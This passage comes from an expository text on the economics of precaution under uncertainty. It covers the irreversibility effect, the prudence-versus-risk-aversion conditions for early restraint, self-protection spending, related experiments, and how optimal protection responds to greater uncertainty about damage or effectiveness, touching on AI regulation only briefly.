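Applying the argument to a policy means comparing how hard each option is to reverse. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that early investment in a policy is lower if the government may be unable to scale the policy back later, and higher if it may be unable to expand it. If the government may be unable to do either, early investment can be lower or higher.

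The options should be compared by what they prevent the decision-maker from doing later. A regulator who delays a harmless product permanently loses this year's benefit of 10 but can still release the product next year, while one who irreversibly releases a harmful product cannot withdraw it. The OECD notes that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy may be irreversible.

McGinnis's case for postponing AI rules is therefore strongest when the rules would commit society to expensive measures that it could not easily abandon, and weakest when the release of an AI system is permanent, as when a developer publishes a model's weights and others copy them. An economic model of AI adoption that treats only deployment as irreversible does not account for rules that are also hard to reverse.

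## When expected learning justifies less exposure today

The irreversibility effect depends on choices that people cannot undo. Gollier and colleagues showed that expected learning can justify early restraint even when people can undo all their choices, but only if the value of extra consumption changes in a particular way as people get richer.

### A good that may turn out to be toxic

Their model has two periods and a free good that may be toxic. Society uses the good in both periods, but any damage comes in the second and is proportional to accumulated use. Asbestos is one of their examples, since the risk of asbestosis seems to depend on how long the exposure lasted.

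Let c₁ and c₂ be consumption of the good in the two periods, and let δ be the share of c₁ that is still toxic in the second. Total exposure is then C = δc₁ + c₂, and each unit of it does damage x, measured in lost consumption. Nobody knows x at the start. A signal arrives between the periods, and people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule before they choose c₂. Society picks c₁ to maximize

u(c₁) + E[ max over c₂ of E( v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) given the signal ) ],

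where u and v are the utility functions for the two periods and E is an average.

In their simulations, the three economists added 100 to consumption in each period to act as other income. They set δ to 0.9 and β to 1, which means no discounting. Damage per unit is 0.8 or 1.15 with equal odds, so a unit consumed in the second period brings a net gain of 0.2 or a net loss of 0.15.

In this model, consuming the good today works like borrowing. Each extra unit consumed now leaves 0.9 toxic units behind, which society can offset by consuming 0.9 units less later. Total exposure then stays the same, so the extra unit reduces later consumption by exactly 0.9 units, whatever x turns out to be. Society enters the second period with future wealth w = 100 − 0.9c₁ and only has to choose its total exposure, C. Its final consumption is w + zC, where z = 1 − x is the net gain or loss per unit of exposure.

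The question about precaution then becomes whether people want to save more when they expect to know more before they place the bet.

### More consumption later, and riskier consumption

Better information changes second-period consumption in two ways, which have opposite effects on caution today. People can use the good heavily after good news and avoid it after bad news, which raises their average consumption. Since they expect to be richer, they have less reason to hold back today (the wealth effect). But people who act on the news also take larger bets, which makes their later consumption more variable, and prudent people respond by setting more aside (the precautionary effect).

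With logarithmic utility, society consumes 5.6 units in the first period and keeps a future wealth of 95. If no signal is coming, its later consumption is 110.8 or 83.1 with equal odds, an average of 97. If it will get a signal that is right 70 percent of the time, its later consumption ranges from 50 to 155, and the average rises to 112.

In this case the two effects cancel. One more unit of later consumption is worth 1/95 on average with or without the signal, so society has no reason to change what it does today.

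### Constant relative risk aversion

Logarithmic utility is the case in which relative risk aversion (γ) equals 1. For other constant values of γ, write exposure as a multiple of wealth, C = kw. Final consumption is then w(1 + kz), and expected utility is

E[(1 + kz)^(1−γ)] × w^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

The best k depends on beliefs p but not on wealth. If H(p) is the value of the first factor at the best k, the value of future wealth is

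H(p) × w^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

Maximum expected utility is a convex function of beliefs, so this expression is convex in p. If γ is below 1, the term 1 − γ is positive and H must be convex too. If γ is above 1, the term is negative and H must be concave.

The value of one extra unit of future wealth is H(p) × w^(−γ), which no longer contains the division by 1 − γ. Better information spreads out later beliefs, so it raises the average of H when γ is below 1 and lowers it when γ is above 1. In the simulations, the 70 percent signal raises the average of H by 7.6 percent at γ = 0.5 and lowers it by 4.2 percent at γ = 2. Society therefore consumes less of the suspect good today at γ = 0.5, because an extra unit of future wealth is worth more, and consumes more of it at γ = 2.

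Treich gives a more general framework, based on the value of information, that covers both this result and the irreversibility effect. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2009) builds on the observation that this value depends on the planner's first-period decision. If the value of information falls as first-period exposure rises, the prospect of learning favours restraint.

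In the earlier release example, information is worth nothing after an irreversible release because the regulator has nothing left to decide. Consuming the toxic good today makes people poorer later but doesn't remove any of their options. When γ is below 1, information adds more utility for rich people than for poor ones, so people benefit from saving before it arrives. When γ is above 1, information adds more utility for poor people.

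### Why prudence must be twice risk aversion

Gollier and colleagues state that, for utility functions in general, expected learning justifies early restraint only if absolute prudence is at least twice absolute risk aversion.

The factor of two is easiest to see when the risk is small. Let Q be the square of the average z divided by the average of z². Society's best bet then raises its average later consumption by about Q/A and the variance by about Q/A². The higher average lowers the value of an extra unit of consumption by a proportion A × Q/A = Q. The higher variance raises that value by ½AP × Q/A² = PQ/(2A), which is the precautionary effect. The precautionary effect is therefore larger when P exceeds 2A. Better information increases Q on average, because Q is a convex function of beliefs.

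This is a demanding condition. Saving against an uncertain income requires only that P be positive. If P is at least A, people become more willing to take a given gamble as they get richer, which many economists find natural. For the toxic good, P must be at least 2A. With constant γ, P/A is (γ + 1)/γ, which is at least 2 only when γ is 1 or less.

Even when P ≥ 2A, expected learning does not always justify less exposure today. The table summarizes the paper's first four propositions. HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion) is the class of utility functions for which 1/A is linear in consumption. It includes quadratic utility and utility functions with constant γ or constant A.

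| Utility function | Kind of risk | Effect of better information on exposure today |
|---|---|---|
| HARA, P above 2A | Any | Lowers it |
| HARA, P equal to 2A | Any | None |
| HARA, P below 2A | Any | Raises it |
| Any, P at least 2A throughout | Small, or only two damage levels | Lowers it |
| Any, P at most 2A throughout | Small, or only two damage levels | Raises it |
| Not HARA | No restriction | Can go either way |

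A person with utility √c + c^0.8 has P above 2A at every level of consumption but is outside the HARA class. If the suspect good must be either fairly safe or clearly harmful, this person consumes less of it while awaiting a study. If three or more levels of damage are possible and the risk is large, the prospect of some improvements in information would lead them to consume more. Gollier and colleagues conclude that attitudes to risk can justify the precautionary principle for every kind of risk only if people have HARA preferences, a class they admit is quite restrictive. They suggest limiting the principle to particular types of risk.

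The two-level case applies to many regulatory disputes, since they are about whether a product is harmful at all. The condition may also apply to longer problems, as work by Carroll and Kimball suggests that the results should still hold with more periods and other, unrelated risks.

### Adding irreversibility

The model so far allows c₂ to be negative, which means that society removes the substance. In the logarithmic example, society reacts to bad news by removing far more than it ever used, which is impossible for most real pollutants.

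Gollier and colleagues therefore add the constraint that c₂ cannot fall below zero, so the stock shrinks only by natural decay. They consider this constraint the lesser problem for climate change. They think the main difficulty is that high emissions today would force deep cuts later, and they doubt that society will want negative emissions.

Their fifth proposition is that, even with the constraint, better information lowers exposure today if P is at least 2A and either utility is HARA or the risk is small or has two levels. The irreversibility effect then adds to the precautionary effect. When P is below 2A, the two effects conflict, and the outcome depends on the parameter values.

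The simulations vary the signal from useless to 70 percent accurate. Gollier and colleagues report that, at γ = 0.5, first-period consumption falls over this range from 10 to 4 without the constraint and to under 2 with it. The 4 seems to be a slip, because their parameters give 4 for a signal that is 67.5 percent accurate and 2.3 for one that is 70 percent accurate. The table below shows first-period consumption recalculated from those parameters.

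| γ | No signal | 70% signal, removal possible | 70% signal, removal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

At γ = 1, irreversibility is the only reason for restraint, and it has no effect until the signal is strong enough that bad news would make society want to remove some of the stock. At γ = 2 with the constraint, consumption rises as the signal improves, dips slightly once the constraint starts to matter, and then rises again. This pattern is the paper's counterexample to any simple rule for people with P below 2A.

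The condition does not imply that a society with a low γ is careful in general. In the first column, where no signal is coming, the society with γ = 0.5 consumes more than three times as much of the suspect good as the one with γ = 2. The γ = 0.5 society consumes less when it expects to learn, but it starts from a much higher level.

The kind of irreversibility also matters. If society could not raise its later consumption above some multiple of today's, restraint now would limit its later options, and the authors think this could reverse their result. Kolstad's point about pollution-control equipment is similar.

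### Why some climate models found little effect

In the early 1990s, William Nordhaus and, separately, Alan Manne and Richard Richels built models of the climate and the economy in which expected learning had little or no effect on the best level of emissions today. Some people took this as support for modest cuts over the following decade.

Gollier and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Many such models use logarithmic utility, for which the wealth effect and the precautionary effect cancel, and they also leave out irreversibility. If so, the finding results from a convenient choice of utility function, and we can learn little about the climate from it. Gollier and colleagues had not tested this explanation and call for further work with a model closer to Nordhaus's. The climate models also have features that the toxic-good model lacks, so the result may have other causes.

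### Is γ below 1?

The condition is only useful if economists can tell whether γ is above or below 1. In 2000, Gollier and colleagues reported econometric estimates from 0.1 to 100. They also noted that γ would have to be around 30 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds (the "equity premium puzzle"). If that figure were right, people should use more of a suspect good while they wait for research. Even so, they call the conditions for precaution "quite restrictive but plausible" in the paper's abstract.

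Two years later, Gollier, one of the three, reported less encouraging evidence. *Optimal prevention of unknown risks* (Gollier 2002) describes a consensus among economists that γ lies between 1 and 10, and "compelling evidence" that it is above 1 for most people. If γ is constant and above 1, P is below 2A, and the 2000 model recommends more exposure while research is under way. Gollier drew on share prices and on the low deductibles that people choose in insurance contracts. Both are difficult to use as evidence, because the standard models can explain them only with implausibly high risk aversion, which may mean that the models are wrong.

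He also wrote that no reliable estimate of prudence existed. Economists who wanted to check the condition had to assume a constant γ and calculate P from it. The result depends heavily on that assumption. For example, someone who needs 50 units of consumption to survive and has logarithmic utility for anything above that has a relative risk aversion of 2 at a consumption of 100. Yet their P is exactly 2A, so expected learning has no effect on them. In general, a person with a relative risk aversion of 2 meets the condition if their relative risk aversion falls by at least 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in consumption. A single estimate of γ therefore can't establish whether the condition holds, nor can an experiment that finds only that most people are prudent.

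Gollier and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for P ≥ 2A. Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proposed measuring risk aversion by −v''/(v')² instead of A. If people become less risk-averse by this measure as they get richer, P is at least 2A. Gollier and colleagues consider this perhaps one of the best arguments for the condition, but it concerns which index to use and gives no evidence that people's risk aversion, measured this way, falls with wealth.

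### Attitudes to risk and attitudes to time

In the model, γ measures both dislike of risk and reluctance to let consumption differ between periods. A person could have one without the other. They might, for example, refuse most gambles but be quite happy to live frugally this year and well the next.

To separate reluctance to shift consumption over time from dislike of risk, let ρ measure the first and γ the second. The person values the risky second period as much as a certain amount mw, where m is the certain amount per unit of wealth w. The value of the second period is then (mw)^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), and one more unit of future wealth is worth m^(1−ρ) × w^(−ρ).

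Better information never lowers m, whatever γ is, because people can ignore it. The value of future wealth therefore rises with better information if ρ is below 1 and falls if ρ is above 1. In this model, whether learning favours restraint depends only on ρ, the attitude to time, while γ affects the size of the effect.

With the same parameters as before, someone with a γ of 2 and a ρ of 0.5 cuts first-period consumption from 10.8 to 8.6 when they expect the 70 percent signal. If γ is 0.5 and ρ is 2, they raise it from 3.3 to 7.2. This fits the finding in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that the case for restraint fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

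It also changes which evidence is relevant. If a γ of 30 inferred from share prices reflected only a dislike of risk, economists could not use it to determine the direction of the effect. A very risk-averse society could still meet the condition. Economists would need to know how readily people accept lower consumption now in return for more later.

### Damage proportional to accumulated use

Gollier and colleagues acknowledge that they got clear results by choosing a specific payoff function. In their model, people can always offset past exposure by using less later, at a known price, because each toxic unit does the same damage as the one before.

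If each additional unit does more damage than the last, the harm from a unit of today's exposure is no longer fixed and depends on the total. In the earlier emissions example, damage rose with the square of total emissions, and a planner who was risk-neutral in net benefits emitted more when they expected to learn. In the toxic-good model, someone with a γ close to zero would hold back instead. The shape of the damage reversed the result without any change in attitudes to risk.

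At the other extreme, damage depends only on what society does today. Suppose a single release causes a fixed loss. People cannot offset it by cutting later use, and advance notice of its size helps only if they can prepare in some other way. If they can't, the signal is worthless and expected learning has no effect on the decision to release. The model best fits harms that build up gradually and that people can still limit after they learn more.

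It also has a single decision-maker who bears all the damage. When millions of people share a pollutant, each bears only a tiny part of the harm they cause, so even people with P above 2A would have little reason to hold back unless a government made them.

### Learning from losses

The signal in the 2000 model comes from researchers, but Gollier argued in his 2002 paper that people usually learn more from the damage. Governments, for example, learned more about the human form of mad cow disease from the number of people who fell ill in Britain than from research on its biology.

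In this second model, people face a possible loss in each period and do not know how likely it is. They can save, and they can pay to reduce the size of the loss. The hazard does not accumulate, so past choices do not increase the present danger. If a loss occurs, people raise their estimate of how likely losses are.

The condition is now reversed, so uncertainty about the probability increases early prevention if P is *below* 2A, which with constant γ means γ above 1. A person who has just suffered a loss is poorer and also expects more losses. If γ is above 1, these worse prospects make each remaining unit of wealth more valuable, so the first loss hurts more than it would if the probability were certain. People buy more prevention in advance to avoid that combination. If γ is below 1, worse prospects make each unit of wealth less valuable, because people will take smaller risks in future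 and need less of a reserve.

Gollier's simulations use a γ of 2, a β of 0.98 and an interest rate of 1 percent. When the chance of a loss is equally likely to be 1 or 10 percent, people leave a loss of 97 percent of their wealth uncovered, compared with 104 percent if they knew the chance was 5.5 percent. The effect is much larger when the chance may be 1 or 50 percent. People then leave only 4.5 percent of their wealth exposed, almost as if they knew the chance was 50 percent. They would leave about 50 percent exposed if they knew the chance was the average of the two.

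For a society with a γ of 2, then, the advice depends on where the information comes from. The society should use more of the suspect good today if it expects to learn about an accumulating hazard from laboratories, but spend more on prevention today if it expects to learn about a recurring hazard from accidents. In the second model, signals from outside research have no effect on early prevention when γ is constant.

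Gollier took his result as a strong argument for the precautionary principle, because he considered a γ above 1 well established. But he also noted that the model does not account for the possibility that people learn more when they take larger risks, or that damage can appear long after the exposure that caused it. He gave mad cow disease and global warming as examples of such delays, so the model does not fully fit two of the hazards that motivated it.

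### Other reasons to act early

Gollier (2001), in *Should we beware of the Precautionary Principle?*, contrasted these results with the advice to look before you leap. Preventive measures work better when people learn before they act, but under the precautionary principle they should not wait. He found five considerations in favor of acting early, including the precautionary effect, the option value of flexibility and the way learning from losses makes early losses worse.

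The remaining two do not depend on learning. Insurers find it hard to cover a poorly understood risk, so people have to bear it themselves, and its social cost should include a premium for that. Uncertainty about how rich future generations will be also raises the value of preventing long-term harm, much as an uncertain income raises the value of savings.

Because these considerations can conflict, Gollier thought the principle would sometimes give good advice and sometimes bad. He recommended a cost-benefit analysis that accounts for scientific uncertainty, and warned that instinct is unreliable. The results above support his warning, since few people would guess that the right response to a coming study depends on whether γ is above or below 1. They also show why the analysis is hard to carry out: it requires estimates of prudence and attitudes to time that a regulator is unlikely to have.

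In a later encyclopedia entry, *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich named three effects that may be consistent with the principle: the irreversibility effect, the precautionary effect and aversion to ambiguity. They added that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence, and that politicians can misuse the principle for demagogy or protectionism.

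## Spending to make a catastrophic loss less likely

The models so far are mostly about how much of a risky activity to allow. But many safety measures involve paying for something that makes an accident less likely, such as an inspection or a stronger dam. Economists call this self-protection, a term from a 1972 article by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker. They distinguished it from self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller if it happens. Rewiring an old house makes a fire less likely, while sprinklers make it less damaging.

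*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that more risk-averse people spend more on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but do not necessarily spend more on self-protection, which makes a loss less likely.

### Why risk aversion does not settle the question

Suppose someone starts with wealth w₀ and spends e on safety, which leaves w = w₀ − e. With probability p(e), which falls as e rises, they then lose a fixed amount L. They choose e to maximize

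p(e) u(w − L) + (1 − p(e)) u(w).

At the best positive level of spending, the benefit of one more unit equals its cost:

−p'(e) × [u(w) − u(w − L)] = p(e) u'(w − L) + (1 − p(e)) u'(w).

The left side is the reduction in the probability of a loss, multiplied by the utility the loss would destroy. The right side is the expected value of the unit spent. The person gives up the unit whether or not the loss happens, and needs it most if it does. For example, a homeowner who is burgled despite hiring a guard must still pay the guard, whereas an insurer would pay the homeowner.

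Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, compares two people, one more risk-averse than the other, with their utilities scaled so that both gain the same from avoiding the loss. The more risk-averse person then values an extra unit of wealth more than the other does if the loss occurs, and less if it doesn't. They therefore give up more utility than the other person when they spend on safety if the loss is likely, and less if it is unlikely.

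In 1999, Jullien and two co-authors showed that a more risk-averse person spends more than a less risk-averse one only if the probability of loss that the less risk-averse person would accept is below a threshold. This threshold depends on both people's utility functions, which makes it hard to test. Peter also reports a result by Sweeney and Beard that, for any two people, there is some safety measure on which the first spends more and another on which the second does. We therefore cannot rank people's general caution by how much they spend on self-protection.

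The ambiguity disappears if the person pays only when the loss does not happen, as when a lawyer charges only for winning (an example Peter takes from Liu and colleagues). The spending then cannot make a loss worse, so the more risk-averse person always spends more. A catastrophe with no survivors is similar, because nobody is left to bear the cost.

### Why prudent people may spend less

Peter gives the example of someone who has 200 and faces a 65 percent chance of losing 100. They can pay 30 to cut that chance to 35 percent. This reduces the expected loss by as much as it costs, so average wealth stays at 135, and the variance is also unchanged.

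The person ends up with 100 or 200 without the measure, and 70 or 170 with it. The measure makes the bad outcome less likely but also worse. Briys and Schlesinger found in 1990 that this is typical of self-protection, which adds risk at low levels of wealth and removes it at high ones. Prudent people particularly dislike risk when they are poor, so they all refuse the measure, while people with quadratic utility are indifferent.

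Someone with logarithmic utility would pay at most about 27 for the measure. They would pay up to about 36 to cut the chance of loss from 35 to 5 percent, although both measures reduce the expected loss by 30. They would pay more for the second measure because it also greatly reduces the variance.

Eeckhoudt and Gollier (2005), in *The impact of prudence on optimal prevention*, compared prudent people with a risk-neutral person, who keeps spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by only one dollar. If the probability of loss is one half at that level of spending, every prudent person spends less than the risk-neutral person. Eeckhoudt and Gollier concluded that prudence and prevention "tend to be opponents rather than allies".

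The result follows from the condition for the best level of spending. At the risk-neutral level, −p'(e) equals 1/L. Li and Dionne (2010), in *The Impact of Prudence on Optimal Prevention Revisited*, substitute this into the condition and find that a person should spend more than the risk-neutral level if

[u(w) − u(w − L)] / L > p u'(w − L) + (1 − p) u'(w).

Here w is wealth after the risk-neutral level of spending, and p is the remaining probability of loss. The left side is the average slope of u over the loss, and the right side is expected marginal utility. The comparison assumes that expected utility has a single peak as spending rises, which is not true of every safety measure.

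When p is one half, the right side is the midpoint between the values of u' at the two ends of the range. A prudent person's u' falls quickly at first and then levels off, so its average over the range is below that midpoint, and the benefit is smaller than the cost. The same reasoning shows that a prudent person never spends more than a risk-neutral one if the remaining probability is above one half.

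### Why a worse loss can weaken the case

Suppose someone with logarithmic utility has 100 left after spending and faces a loss of 90 with probability p. The average slope of utility between 10 and 100 is ln(100/10)/90, or about 0.0256. Marginal utility is 0.01 without the loss and 0.1 after it, so expected marginal utility is 0.01 + 0.09p. This is below the average slope only if p is less than about 17 percent.

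For a loss of 99, the average slope rises to 0.0465. But the loss leaves the person with only 1, so an extra unit is then worth 1. Expected marginal utility is 0.01 + 0.99p, which is below 0.0465 only if the probability is below about 4 percent. The worse loss nearly doubles the benefit of making it less likely, but each unit spent reduces utility ten times as much if the loss still happens.

The table gives the cut-off for other losses and values of γ. A person spends more than the risk-neutral level if the remaining probability is below the cut-off.

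| Loss out of 100 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.7% | 48.2% | 47.4% | 45.6% |
| 50 | 41.4% | 38.6% | 33.3% | 24.4% |
| 90 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| 99 | 9.1% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Greater risk aversion lowers the cut-off in every row. As the loss approaches everything the person has, the cut-off falls towards zero.

When the cut-off is low, the person sometimes spends less on preventing the larger loss, but not always, because the risk-neutral level of spending rises with the loss. At a 10 percent probability, the person with logarithmic utility will spend one more unit only if it reduces the chance of a 90-unit loss by at least 0.8 percentage points, or the chance of a 99-unit loss by at least 2.4 points. So they would reject some safety measures against the larger loss that they would accept against the smaller one. At a 1 percent probability,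 by contrast, the larger loss justifies slightly more effort.

Whether a probability falls below the cut-off also depends on the time period. Peter estimates that an American home has about a 1 percent chance of being burgled in a year, but a 14 percent chance over the 15-year life of an alarm system. Under logarithmic utility, the one-year probability is below the cut-offs for losses of both 90 and 99, but the 15-year probability is below only the cut-off for a loss of 90.

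A regulator who does not know the whole utility function could use a shortcut. Li and Dionne show that a person spends more than the risk-neutral level if absolute prudence, P, at the wealth left after the loss is no more than (1 − 2p)/(pL). They first presented this condition as necessary and sufficient. Their revised version correctly claims only that it is sufficient when P falls with wealth. The logarithmic example with a loss of 90 shows that the condition is not necessary, since it holds only up to a probability of 5 percent, while the exact cut-off for extra spending is about 17 percent.

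### Paying before the danger arrives

In these examples, the spending and the possible loss come out of the same wealth. But people often pay for safety long before the loss could occur. *Optimal prevention and prudence in a two-period model* (Menegatti, 2009) showed that this delay can reverse Eeckhoudt and Gollier's result.

Suppose a person has income w₁ today and w₂ later, when the loss may happen. They choose e to maximize

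u(w₁ − e) + p(e) u(w₂ − L) + (1 − p(e)) u(w₂).

Spending on safety now makes the decision-maker poorer today but no poorer after the loss. They should spend more than the risk-neutral level if the average slope of the utility function u over the loss exceeds u'(w₁ − e), the value of an extra unit of money today. Here w₁ is wealth today and e is the risk-neutral level of spending. Menegatti assumes that, at this level, consumption today equals average consumption later, which removes any other reason to move money between the periods.

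If the remaining probability is one half, average later consumption is halfway between the good and bad outcomes. A prudent person's u' is convex, so its average over the range exceeds its value at that halfway point. Prudence therefore increases spending. For a risk-averse and prudent person, the result also holds at lower probabilities, because average later consumption is then higher and a unit spent today is worth less.

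The effect of a worse loss also reverses. With logarithmic utility and a later income of 100, the person spends more than the risk-neutral level if the probability of losing 90 is below about 68 percent, or if the probability of losing 99 is below about 79 percent.

Menegatti's result no longer holds if people can save. In a 2017 model that Peter describes in his survey, people can borrow and save freely, and all of Eeckhoudt and Gollier's results hold again. Money spent on safety could instead have been saved and would have helped after a loss, so its cost is again measured by expected marginal utility in the later period, as in the one-period model. Prudent people save more and spend less on self-protection. Hofmann and Peter (2016), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, likewise found that, with saving, people with more concave utility choose more self-protection only if the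 probability of loss is small enough.

For public policy, the choice between the two models depends partly on whether savings would be useful after the catastrophe. A country can set money aside to rebuild after a flood, so a reserve fund is an alternative to flood defences. If a catastrophe would destroy the reserves or leave nothing to buy with them, saving is a poor substitute for prevention, and Menegatti's model fits better.

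None of these models includes learning. Immordino added it in 2000 by letting people receive information about how severe a loss would be. Better information had no clear effect in general, but it reduced self-protection for people with constant absolute risk aversion. The toxic-good model has a similar implication for such people, because their absolute prudence (P) is less than twice their absolute risk aversion (A). Peter concludes that Immordino's result makes it hard to reconcile the precautionary principle with self-protection.

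### Experiments on prudence and prevention

*Higher order risk attitudes and prevention under different timings of loss* (Masuda and Lee, 2018) tested the two theories on 119 people in Osaka and Seoul. It first measured prudence with ten choices between lotteries. In one, participants had an equal chance of winning 900 or 600 yen, and had to choose which prize to attach to a coin flip that would add or subtract 200 yen. The prudent choice was the larger prize. About 60 percent made the prudent choice all ten times.

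Participants then played ten rounds of a prevention game. They could spend up to 300 units to reduce the chance of losing 800. Spending e units left a 200/(200 + e) probability of the loss. A risk-neutral person would spend 200, which leaves the probability at one half. For 69 participants, the loss came out of the same 1,100 units as the spending, and the experimenters resolved it at the end of the session. The other 50 spent from 1,100 units paid that day, and any loss came out of another 1,300 due a week later.

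Theory predicts that prudent people spend less than 200 in the first group and more than 200 in the second. Someone with logarithmic utility and no other money would spend about 96 in the first and 212 in the second. Participants spent an average of 180.5 in the first group and 182.8 in the second, which is not a significant difference. Masuda and Lee describe both averages as significantly below 200, but the second is significantly below only at the 10 percent level.

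More prudent participants also spent less in both groups, with correlations of −0.36 when the loss was immediate and −0.38 when it came later. The first result supports Eeckhoudt and Gollier, while the second contradicts Menegatti. However, the correlations may depend heavily on a few people, because so many participants had the highest possible score. Participants with five or fewer prudent choices spent about 265 on average, compared with about 165 for those with ten.

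The delayed-loss treatment is also a weak test of Menegatti's model. Participants had money outside the laboratory and could easily shift spending across a week, which makes the model with saving more relevant. Masuda and Lee mention this possibility but suggest instead that people respond too little to changes in probability, which would explain low spending in both groups. Their experiment could not test either explanation.

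Peter describes a 2021 experiment by Lambregts and colleagues on insurance that might fail to pay, a decision with the same formal structure as self-protection. Risk-averse participants bought more protection, especially when the probability of loss was below one half, and prudent participants bought less. These results are close to what the one-period theory predicts. Ambiguity aversion had no effect.

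There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Prudence and Prevention* (Mayrhofer and Schmitz, 2025) compared people's measured risk preferences with whether they got a flu vaccine. Among people who were over 60 or chronically ill, the more prudent were less likely to get vaccinated. The study found no such link among younger and healthier people, few of whom got vaccinated.

Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, question the usual way of measuring prudence. Counting prudent choices, as Masuda and Lee did, shows how often people choose the prudent option but not necessarily how prudent they are. Schneider and Sutter instead estimated the shape of the utility function for 658 children and adolescents from the sure payment each considered as good as a lottery. Both prudence and risk aversion were related to self-reported preventive behaviour.

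## How optimal precaution responds to an increase in risk

A danger can become more uncertain without getting worse on average. Scientists who had expected a loss of 50 might now think it will be either 20 or 80, with equal odds. Whether people should then take more precautions depends on what they are uncertain about. The method for working this out comes from the economics of saving.

### From saving to other precautions

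Leland in 1968 and Sandmo in 1970 found that people save more against a riskier future income if u''' is positive, which means that u' is convex. A saver sets money aside until a unit today is worth as much as a unit later is worth on average:

u'(w − s) = E[u'(y + s)].

Here w is income today, s is saving and y is the uncertain later income. If u' is convex, adding noise to y without changing its average raises the right side, because the value of an extra unit rises more in bad years than it falls in good ones. The person therefore saves more.

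*Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) showed that this theory has the same mathematical form as the theory of risk aversion, with −u' in place of u, so P has the same form as A with each derivative one order higher.

Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, started from the idea that adding noise to a quantity should make it riskier. In 1971, they studied how people should respond to an increase in risk. Suppose someone chooses b to maximize the average of V(θ, b), where θ is uncertain. At the best b, the average marginal benefit of b is zero. If the marginal benefit is convex in θ, adding noise to θ raises that average above zero, so the person should choose a larger b. They should choose a smaller b if it is concave. Epstein's condition for learning has the same form but applies to later beliefs instead of outcomes.

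### Doubt about damage and doubt about effectiveness

Suppose someone has 100 units today and will have 100 next year, minus a loss of 50. Each unit they spend on protection today reduces the loss by one unit. With no discounting, any risk-averse person spends 25, which leaves 75 in each year.

Now let the loss x be uncertain, and let the measure remove a share a of it. If Y is next year's income before the loss, the marginal benefit of a larger share is

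x · u'(Y − (1 − a)x).

The second derivative of the marginal benefit of protection with respect to the damage x is −2(1 − a)u'' + (1 − a)²x u''', which is positive for everyone who is risk-averse and prudent. Greater uncertainty about the damage therefore justifies more protection, because the measure prevents the most loss when the damage is largest, which is also when each unit of prevented loss is worth the most. Even people with quadratic utility, who are risk-averse but not prudent, choose more protection, because the u'' term is still positive.

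Doubt about whether the measure works usually has the opposite effect. Suppose the loss L is certain, but each unit spent saves an uncertain amount e. The marginal benefit of spending s is then

e · u'(Y − L + es),

which is convex in e only where e·s·P is at least 2. With logarithmic utility, consumption of 100 and a saving es of 5, e·s·P is only 0.1. If the measure turns out to work well, each unit spent does more good, but the person is also better off and needs the help less. The two possibilities don't balance out, and doubt lowers spending.

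In the table, the loss is either certain to be 50 or equally likely to be 20 or 80. Effectiveness is either certain to be 1 or equally likely to be 0.4 or 1.6, the same percentage spread.

| Spending on protection | Quadratic utility | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything certain | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Damage uncertain | 28.8 | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 29.8 |
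| Effectiveness uncertain | 21.2 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 22.4 | 23.7 |

Severe losses are an important exception. With constant γ, doubt about a measure's effectiveness raises spending on it if what it saves makes up at least 2/(γ + 1) of the person's remaining consumption, which is all of it at γ = 1, two-thirds at γ = 2 and 40 percent at γ = 4. If the loss is 95 instead of 50, people spend 47.5 on a measure that is certain to work. When its effectiveness is in doubt, someone with logarithmic utility cuts this to 46.3, but someone with a γ of 2 raises it to 51.0. The second person has almost nothing else to live on and buys extra in case the protection works badly.

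Keenan and Snow (2018), in *Direction and Intensity of Risk Preference at the Third Order*, separate predictions that depend only on the sign of u''' from those that depend on the size of the prudence index. The response to doubt about a precaution's effectiveness depends on the size of the index, so a regulator would need to know how prudent people are, not just that they are prudent.

Uncertainty about the size of a loss is therefore a fairly robust reason to spend more on protection, while uncertainty about whether the protection will work is usually a reason to spend less. The second result matters for measures such as AI safety research, whose productivity is unknown. Both results assume that people pay in advance, out of money that the loss cannot reduce. If the payment and the loss came out of the same wealth, as in the one-period model of self-protection, a riskier loss would also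 increase the utility people give up by paying.

### Rare, severe losses

Variance is a poor guide to this kind of caution. Suppose one uncertain income is 80 or 120 with equal probability, and another is 105 with probability 16/17 and 20 with probability 1/17. Both have a mean of 100 and a variance of 400, but a saver with logarithmic utility and 100 units today saves 2.0 when facing the first and 6.4 when facing the second, which carries a small chance of a severe loss.

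Neither income is riskier than the other in Rothschild and Stiglitz's sense. Replacing the even gamble with the rare disaster increases *downside risk*, because it moves the variation from good outcomes to bad ones. All prudent people dislike this change. For them to also save more, the fourth derivative of utility, u'''', has to be negative, a property economists call temperance.

Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger (2006) interpret these properties as preferences for keeping bad things apart. Prudent people prefer to attach a coin flip to the larger of two prizes, as most of Masuda and Lee's participants did. A temperate person who faces two unrelated coin flips would rather get exactly one of them for certain than have an even chance of getting both or neither. Jouini, Napp and Nocetti (2013), in *Economic Consequences of Nth-Degree Risk Increases and Nth-Degree Risk Attitudes*, study how choices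 respond to risk increases of any order.

Protection follows the same pattern as saving. For the measure that removes a share of the loss, the third derivative of the marginal benefit is 3(1 − a)²u''' − (1 − a)³x u''''. This is positive for prudent and temperate people, who therefore buy more protection when a loss becomes rarer but more severe, even if its average and variance stay the same.

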